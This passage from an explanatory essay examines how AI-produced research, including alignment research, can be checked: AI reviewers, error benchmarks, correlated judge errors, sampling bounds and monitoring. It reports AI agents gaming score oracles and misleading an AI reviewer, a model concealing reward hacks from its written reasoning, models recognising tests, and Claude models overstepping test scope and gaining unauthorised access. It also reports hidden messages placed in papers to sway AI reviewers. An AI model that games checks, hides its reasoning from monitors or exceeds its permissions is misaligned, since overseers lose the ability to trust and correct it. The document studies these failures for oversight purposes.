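Jiang and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for fabrication while writing their reviews. In a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. In another test, they asked the models to detect fabrication without writing a review. On this task, o3 caught 98% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 84% of the real ones.

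These models are much weaker than current ones and couldn't search the literature or run code. A better reviewer should at least let its own objections affect its score. But invented data can be perfectly consistent, and then the paper contains no more evidence of fraud than it does of best-run selection. Requiring raw data and logs would make such a paper harder to produce, although a determined fraudster could invent those too.

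### Finding errors that are on the page

But a reader can find a wrong equation or a miscalculated percentage from the paper alone. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of such errors. It contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, 32 of which led to retractions. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of those in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

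Only 6.1% of o3's reports matched an error on SPOT's list. SPOT counts every other report as false, but a paper can contain errors that its authors never acknowledged. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT's precision is therefore not the share of criticisms that are true. When Bianchi and colleagues had people examine the mistakes that their GPT-5 checker had flagged, 83.2% were real. The two studies used different models and papers, but the different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap.

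Newer models do better on SPOT, but it is unclear by how much. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a single pass, found more than half of the equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The paper cites the original 21.1% alongside this result but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The older figure covers every kind of error, and equations were already o3's strongest category, so the real improvement is smaller than the two figures suggest.

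The same Gemini model caught 42 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers, at about three cents a paper. It raised 203 points in all, or about 20 per paper for an author to work through.

Scores on planted errors also depend on how hard the errors are to find. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors into published papers, and the researchers then discarded the errors that a model could find. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 inserted and 39% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted were left. A low score on these remaining errors doesn't mean that a model would miss most errors in ordinary papers.

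### Errors that people had missed

AI checkers now regularly find mistakes that human reviewers missed, as Bianchi and colleagues' checker did in refereed papers. *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (Nature, August 2026) reported that AI agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

The checkers and human reviewers find partly different errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared several models with a human evaluator on papers about microbes and cancer. The human found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of those four, but also three that the human had missed.

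References are especially well suited to checking. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the company GPTZero had run its software on the citations in a set of NeurIPS papers, and that an employee had verified each flag by hand. According to Retraction Watch, the audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* also relied on AI, which separated invented references from harmless formatting differences.

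This is good evidence that AI checkers are worth running, particularly at a few cents a paper. But it is mostly evidence about their flags, which people can confirm one at a time. A clean report is much less informative. A checker that catches 42% of errors will give a clean report to 58% of papers with exactly one error. The successes concern formulas, percentages and references, which a checker can test against the paper itself or a database. They don't weaken the case for logs, because a checker that reads only the paper can't detect which runs a system dropped.

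### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

A check can also become less reliable once authors know how it works. Jr. AI Scientist, for example, raised its review scores by inventing experiments. Luo and colleagues note that human researchers have put hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that rewording a paper can change its AI review score without changing the reported content.

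In November 2026 Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of where this could lead. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick one based on superficial signs of quality. Both groups gradually shift towards whatever pays better. In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, exploratory work costs 0.20 and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.10, so an author's average payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

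| | Careful reviewers | Quick reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

When all reviewers are careful, authors benefit more from exploratory research than from acceptance-oriented research. Once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, the reverse is true. Acceptance-oriented papers take less effort to produce, and they increase reviewers' workload. Once more than half of authors write them, reviewers also benefit more from reviewing quickly. The community therefore ends up in one of two stable states, exploratory work with careful review or acceptance-oriented work with quick review, depending on where it starts and how fast authors and reviewers adapt.

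Both states accept 65% of submissions, so you couldn't tell from the number of publications which one a field was in. The scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the quick one. The quick state's value is lower because Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted paper of the acceptance-oriented kind is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the quick state would be better. They chose the numbers for illustration and say the model isn't a forecast for any particular conference.

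In this example, careful audits are guaranteed to move a field out of the quick state only if they cover more than 75% of submissions. With fewer audits, a field where quick review is already universal stays there, because an author or reviewer who changes alone ends up worse off. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can work, but only if it continues until enough authors and reviewers have changed for the change to last without it.

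Requiring workflow logs would give developers a reason to make the logs look clean. Luo and colleagues' auditor can find a dropped run only if the system recorded it, and they caution that it may miss misuse that never appears in the logs. A journal that relied on logs would therefore want them recorded by separate software that the AI scientist system could not edit or switch off.

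## Combining checks: sampling, shared mistakes and cost

Experts can't check everything that AI systems now produce, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. They can also use easier checks to decide what else to read.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a share p of the outputs are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no wrong ones is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

e^(−pn) = 0.05 when pn ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

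If experts check n outputs thoroughly and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 60 clean outputs, this upper bound is 5%, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who might conclude from a series of operations without complications that there was no risk.

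Refereeing 60 of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would take about 90 expert-days, compared with about 1,100 for all of them. If all 60 were correct, up to 36 of the 722 (5%) could still be wrong, and the sample wouldn't show which. One error among the 60 would raise that upper limit to about 8%.

The rule requires a random sample. If a company picks its 60 best papers for inspection, the results reveal little about the rest, and even a random sample of OpenAI's manuscripts would reveal little about the attempts it didn't publish.

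It also fails if the check misses errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm when a study reports none. If the check misses a fraction m of errors, the limit becomes 3/(n(1 − m)), so missing half of them raises a 5% limit to 10%.

Finally, the rule assumes that the outputs are independent. Suppose the 60 papers use only six datasets between them, and a fault in a dataset ruins every paper that uses it. If such faults are the only source of error, the sample amounts to six independent results, and the limit is about 39%.

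### Two checks on the same output

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second check instead misses half of the errors that the first one misses, 10% get past both. Adding a check also adds false alarms. Two independent checks that each reject 5% of correct outputs will together reject almost 10%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that both checks miss is:

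m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

ρ is the correlation between the checks' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example, a correlation of 0.375 raises the combined miss rate from 4% to 10%. Some pairs of language models have lower correlations, but the strongest models often have higher ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

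Recent models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges had 8% error rates and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on almost 5%, so the second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

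Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Their three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine older models from seven families. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

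These figures may exaggerate the problem. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Accurate models make so few real mistakes that a handful of wrong official answers could distort the figures. Kohli's official answers were majority votes by 100 people on sentences whose meaning was often debatable.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition problems in mathematics, where answers are clearer. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Some of these failures may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, since the strongest models solve most of these problems easily. If the failures are real, no vote among the 67 models could correct them.

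Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different families did little to stop two checkers from accepting the same false claims. They tested pairs of classifiers that judged claims by reading the internal activity of open models. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing accurate checkers matters much more than choosing unrelated ones.

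Human reviewers probably share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Most of these studies used short questions, and the pattern may differ for reviews of research papers. But in Litvak's test with psychology papers, every AI reviewer missed the same seven omissions.

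### Whether models favour their own work

A model reviewing answers might also be more likely to accept a wrong one if it wrote that answer itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. When the models used their own verdicts to correct themselves over five rounds, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers in every dataset ended up wrong and accepted.

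The evidence on mathematical proofs is mixed. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports that more flawed proofs got through when the same model wrote and checked them, even in separate calls. But *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that favouritism within model families was negligible after accounting for the quality of the proofs, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no compelling evidence of it. In that last study, OpenAI's o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of those by a Gemini model. The gap could mean that o3 tends to miss its own mistakes, or that its proofs are harder to judge.

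Reviewers who use AI can appear to favour AI-assisted papers even when they don't. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three AI conferences. At one of them, reviewers who used AI gave higher scores than those who didn't, by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 for other papers. The difference was larger for AI-assisted papers because AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

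*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) helps to reconcile these results. Strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference occurs mostly when the model is bad at the task it is judging. A model that can't identify why a step fails will probably make the mistake as an author and miss it as a reviewer. Using a reviewer model from another company removes any self-preference, but that model may miss the mistake too.

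When one AI system reviews another's work, the review is most useful if it draws on new information. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answers and asked the models to solve the problems afresh, the models made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the one system that always retrieved and read the cited papers caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. Lean proof checks and workflow logs also provide information that another reading of the paper can't.

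### When results depend on one another

AI systems can build on each other's results faster than people can check them. Suppose a lemma is wrong and five later papers depend on it:

```
Lemma A (wrong)
├── Paper B uses A
│   ├── Paper D uses B
│   └── Paper E uses B
└── Paper C uses A
    └── Paper F uses C
```

As with OpenAI's three linked withdrawals, a referee who checked only the new steps in D would find nothing wrong. D's conclusion might still be true, but the paper would not give a good reason to believe it.

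Now suppose nobody knows whether A is wrong, and each of the six results has a 1% chance of containing an error of its own. If none relied on another, the expected number of unsound results would be 0.06. With these links it is about 0.14, because D, for example, is unsound if A, B or D itself contains an error. Confirming that A is right reduces the expected number by 0.06, while confirming F reduces it by only 0.01. An expert with time to check one result should therefore choose A.

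Heavy use of a result can expose an error in it, because later results may contradict one another. But this can take a long time. Experts came to doubt one influential 1996 mathematics paper only thirty years later.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that when authors leave a claim unchecked, checking it falls to reviewers, who can't reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis. It recommends giving reviewers a compact map that shows which claims depend on which and what remains unverified. Reviewers could then sample the results that many other claims depend on at a higher rate.

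### What checking costs

A check costs anywhere from a few cents to tens of thousands of dollars. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that compares a paper's claims with the literature and can run experiments. *AppliedScientist* (2026) also revises the paper over five rounds, which accounts for most of its cost. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports the replication figures, which come from a cancer biology project.

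| Check | Cost for each paper or proof |
|---|---|
| One reading by an AI model, in Litvak's test | About $0.03 |
| AI review against the literature | $3.20 |
| The same, with an experiment | $14.40 |
| AI review and revision, with experiments | About $65 and 9 hours |
| Expert refereeing at First Proof | Up to 1.5 expert-days |
| Replication in cancer biology | $52,574 and 197 weeks |

AI has made it much cheaper to check a paper for mistakes, look up references and rerun code. It has also cut the time needed to write a large formal proof from years to days. It has done less to reduce the time experts need to decide whether a formal statement means what its author intended, or whether a result is new. Laboratory replication is still slow, partly because of poor records. The cancer project set out to repeat 193 experiments but found public data for only four, and none of the papers described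 its methods in enough detail to repeat the experiments. Complete workflow logs could save some of the work of replicating AI-run research.

Cheap checks can also save expert time by filtering what experts read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many solutions an expert must read to find one valid one. If p is the share of solutions that are wrong, m the filter's miss rate and a its false alarm rate, the number is:

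1 + pm / ((1 − p)(1 − a))

If 95% of solutions are wrong, an expert without a filter reads 20 for each valid one. OSVerify, a filter from Nie and colleagues, searches each part of a solution for possible errors, then checks whether each error is real and serious. On research-level problems, with a small open model and a false alarm rate of 5%, OSVerify missed 42% of the wrong solutions, while a simple vote by the same model missed 64%. At those rates, the expert would read about 9 solutions for each valid one with OSVerify, or 14 with the vote.

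On open problems, where nobody knows in advance which solutions are valid, experts could estimate these rates by checking random samples of what the filter accepts and rejects. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, but this doesn't show how many of the main results were wrong.

A claim that a quick check can't verify may still be correct, so it is worth checking further. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) re-examined 172 claims by AI scientist systems that a first audit couldn't verify. With more evidence, the second review supported 113 of them, found that 34 had drifted from their evidence, and left 25 unresolved.

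Different checks also look for different kinds of error. In the table, "caught" means that competent people or reliable software usually find the error using that check. Most automated checks don't test whether a result is new or answers the right question, so a paper could pass several of them and still be useless.

| Check | False claim | Invalid support | Wrong question | Not new | Misreported method |
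|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert refereeing of a proof | Caught | Caught | Caught | Sometimes caught | Not tested for |
| Lean | Caught | Caught | Not tested for | Not tested for | Not tested for |
| AI search for errors in the paper | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Not tested for | Not tested for | Sometimes caught |
| Literature search by people or AI | Not tested for | Not tested for | Not tested for | Sometimes caught | Not tested for |
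| Rerunning the submitted code | Sometimes caught | Not tested for | Not tested for | Not tested for | Sometimes caught |
| Audit of logs and code | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Not tested for | Sometimes caught |
| Specialist reanalysis of the data | Sometimes caught | Caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Replication with new data | Caught | Sometimes caught | Not tested for | Not tested for | Sometimes caught |

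## AI-produced alignment research and how each kind of it can be checked

Alignment researchers produce theorems, training methods, tests of how models behave, explanations of what happens inside them, conceptual arguments, and assessments of whether a particular model is safe. A check that suits one of these can be useless for another. For example, Lean can verify a theorem about AI systems, but it can't determine whether a new model will deceive people.

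| Output | Example of a subtle error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The proof is valid, but real AI systems don't satisfy one of its assumptions | An expert comparing the assumptions with a real system |
| Training experiment with a score | The method exploits a quirk of the test | A new task that the researcher never saw |
| Evaluation of a model's behaviour | The model behaves well because it recognises the test | A more realistic version of the test, or records of real use |
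| Explanation of a network's inner workings | The signal tracks something that usually accompanies the supposed cause | Data that separate the two, or an experiment that changes the signal |
| Conceptual argument | A key word changes meaning halfway through | A critic looking for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails |
| Safety assessment | A safeguard has a gap that nobody noticed | An outsider with access to the underlying records |

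### Theorems

Suppose an AI system can either act straight away or first ask a person, who will allow the action only if it is beneficial. The action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −5. Acting is worth 7 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5). Asking is worth 8 on average, because the person blocks the harmful cases. This is a simplified version of the off-switch game from alignment research. The general result is easy to prove. If the action's value is U, asking yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than U. A system designed to get the best outcome therefore never does worse by asking.

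The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person judges wrongly 20% of the time, asking is worth only 6.2 (0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 5), and the system would do better to act without permission. An AI-written paper could have this assumption in a definition and a claim in its abstract that AI systems have no reason to resist oversight. Lean would accept the proof, and a referee who checked every line would find no invalid step. Somebody has to compare the definitions with how people and models really behave.

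### An experiment on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to research weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for one that people may face themselves, supervising AI systems more capable than they are. In the main task, a small, unreliable model supplied the labels for training a larger one to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

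The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct labels, then a method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked longer, a combined 800 hours, and could invent new methods. But at about $22 an hour, few laboratories would object to the cost of the extra time.

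The agents had no access to the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a separate program, which returned a score, and they could do this as often as they liked. They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right.
- On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also grouped the programs by which AI model had probably written them, because some groups were right more often.
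- They trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five test items they were least sure of.

The researchers had predicted none of these. The shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks are the hardest to spot from a score, because the score is real and rerunning the code would reproduce it. But these shortcuts don't use the weak model's labels, so they don't show how to learn from an unreliable supervisor.

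The team set aside harder problems to test whether methods worked on data that differed from the training data. This is the usual precaution, but it failed here because the shortcuts also worked on those problems. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chatbot task, where shortcuts were harder to find. Even there, the agents could tune their methods on the test data because scoring was unlimited, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

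A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks. The team tried two of them on the mathematics and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, apparently because it relied on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the original search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented the idea poorly. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

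### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment with better protection against gaming. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

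The agents never saw the test questions. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but none of it on a third would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Before seeing any results, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. This check guards against the mismatch between method and code that Google found in many AI-written papers.

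The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden test. If the methods had no effect, the chance of ten successes out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The improvements carried over to models with up to 4.7 times as many parameters. They also almost always carried over to Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

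Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' methods also weren't especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed an approach from a 2023 paper.

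An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans (some cases involved more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

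The 2.4% is a minimum. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the agents may have cheated in ways it would not recognise. Some of the cheating was also easy to detect because the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, in which one agent described resubmission as "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

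In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. A different audit would be needed to show how much of the improvement is real.

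### OpenAI's count of completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often the company's agents finish the work its researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied greatly with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a finished model.

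An agent can complete a research task correctly without establishing the result that a paper claims. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to measure what share of deceptive answers a filter catches, and the agent correctly reports 92%. If all the deceptive answers in the test were crude, the filter could still miss most of the subtle kind, and a paper that called the filter reliable would be wrong.

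The 46% also doesn't show how many of the other tasks failed visibly and how many ended in a plausible but wrong analysis. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the improvement since March may come from choosing better. The figure covers AI research in general, not just alignment research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some components.

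### Evaluations of model behaviour

A behavioural evaluation puts a model in a situation and records what it does. On 4 August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had behaved badly in a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

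A shorter evaluation could have missed this. At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs would all be clean about 10% of the time. Even after 43 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 7%, by the 3/n rule for samples without errors, and that limit would apply only to situations like those tested.

Good behaviour in a test can also have more than one explanation. AISI and Anthropic both later compared Mythos 5 with other models and found it the most aggressive. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised that they were being tested. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could repeat the test at different levels of realism, since a model that behaves well only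 when it recognises a test should behave worse as the test becomes more realistic.

Training can also improve a score without improving the behaviour the score is meant to measure. AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. An AI agent that designs an evaluation and then trains a model to pass it would face the same difficulty.

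### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many evaluations rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this evidence can become misleading. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

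Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) quotes the figures from Google's full report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the hacking-related words would have concluded that the model was hacking much less.

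If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%, compared with the 61% fall in the words. Counting words is therefore a poor way to measure the number of hacks, even those the model mentions.

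Google found the problem by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so other models might show a larger or smaller effect.

The case matters for AI-produced alignment research because Chen and colleagues' monitor looked for cheating by reading the agents' reasoning. If earlier training had penalised the agents for writing about cheating, the monitor might have found less of it even if they cheated just as often. A monitor that also checked the submitted models and training data against the rules would not rely on the reasoning alone.

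### Explanations of a network's inner workings

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its answers. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Suppose an AI system trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and the probe is right 90% of the time. The system reports that the probe has found where the network represents truth. But 90% of the false statements in the data contain the word "not", compared with 10% of the true ones, so a probe that detected only that word would also be right 90% of the time.

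Testing the probe on new data would expose this error if half of the true statements and half of the false ones contained "not". A probe that detects the word instead of truth would be only 50% accurate on that data. Researchers can also change the signal inside the network and see whether the network's answers change as the explanation predicts. Rereading the paper or rerunning the code would not expose the error.

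One method in Wen and colleagues' experiment used such a probe and scored 0.93. The probe searched the strong model's internal activity for a "truth direction" without using labels. This kind of search doesn't show which end of the direction means true, so the method chose the end that agreed with the weak model more often. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak model agreed.

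The score is good evidence that the method helps with training, but poor evidence that the direction represents truth, because the direction might represent something else that helps to identify better responses, such as a fluent style. Several other parts of the method, including an ensemble of 16 models, could also account for much of the score. One check would be to replace the direction with randomly chosen ones, as Nusrat and Nusrat did with genes, and see how far the score falls.

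Agents in the August experiment used a finding from interpretability more directly. To make models resist disguised harmful requests, they combined safety training with edits to a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. If a model refuses more after such an edit alone, the direction affects refusal. But refusal may also depend on other mechanisms in the model, which an attacker could exploit.

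### Conceptual arguments

Some alignment questions concern systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to argue about them without a proof or an experiment. A subtle error often hides in a word. Consider this argument:

1. Training has made the model honest.
2. An honest model does not hide its intentions.
3. Therefore the model will not hide its intentions.

In the first line, "honest" can only mean that the model gave answers that graders considered honest, but in the second it means that the model doesn't try to mislead anyone. Writing out the definition each time would reveal the change in meaning. So would searching for counterexamples, because the first line is true and the conclusion is false for a model that gives honest answers only when it expects someone to check them.

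Wen and colleagues' development work offers some evidence that a plausible argument for a research idea is not enough to show that it will work. They had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, then had agents pursue them. The results were much worse than when agents developed ideas as they worked, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Human researchers also proposed ideas that failed. In the August experiment, on three of the seven failures, none of their ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

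In both experiments, scoring the ideas exposed the bad ones within hours. For an argument about a future system, the best available check is usually criticism by people who disagree with its conclusion. Even then, we can't measure what fraction of the errors the critics miss, because there is no complete list of errors to compare their findings with.

### Safety assessments of a particular model

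A safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement about one model or group of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. It gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the new models, and tests of the new models.

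These grounds overlap. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. If they do, the results for earlier and newer models could mislead in the same way. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may catch mistakes in the argument, but Claude's approval adds little independent evidence because Claude belongs to the same family as the models under assessment.

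An assessment can also rely on a safeguard that isn't working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The company also changed an earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after finding an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse. Readers of the earlier assessment couldn't have found that gap from the text because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

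AI already does some of the searching behind such assessments, and it has made at least one consequential mistake. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. The company found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

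Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were an easier test than unknown ones would be.

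Outside reviewers can notice problems that the public can't. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's case using the internal version of the report. The reviewers agreed the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

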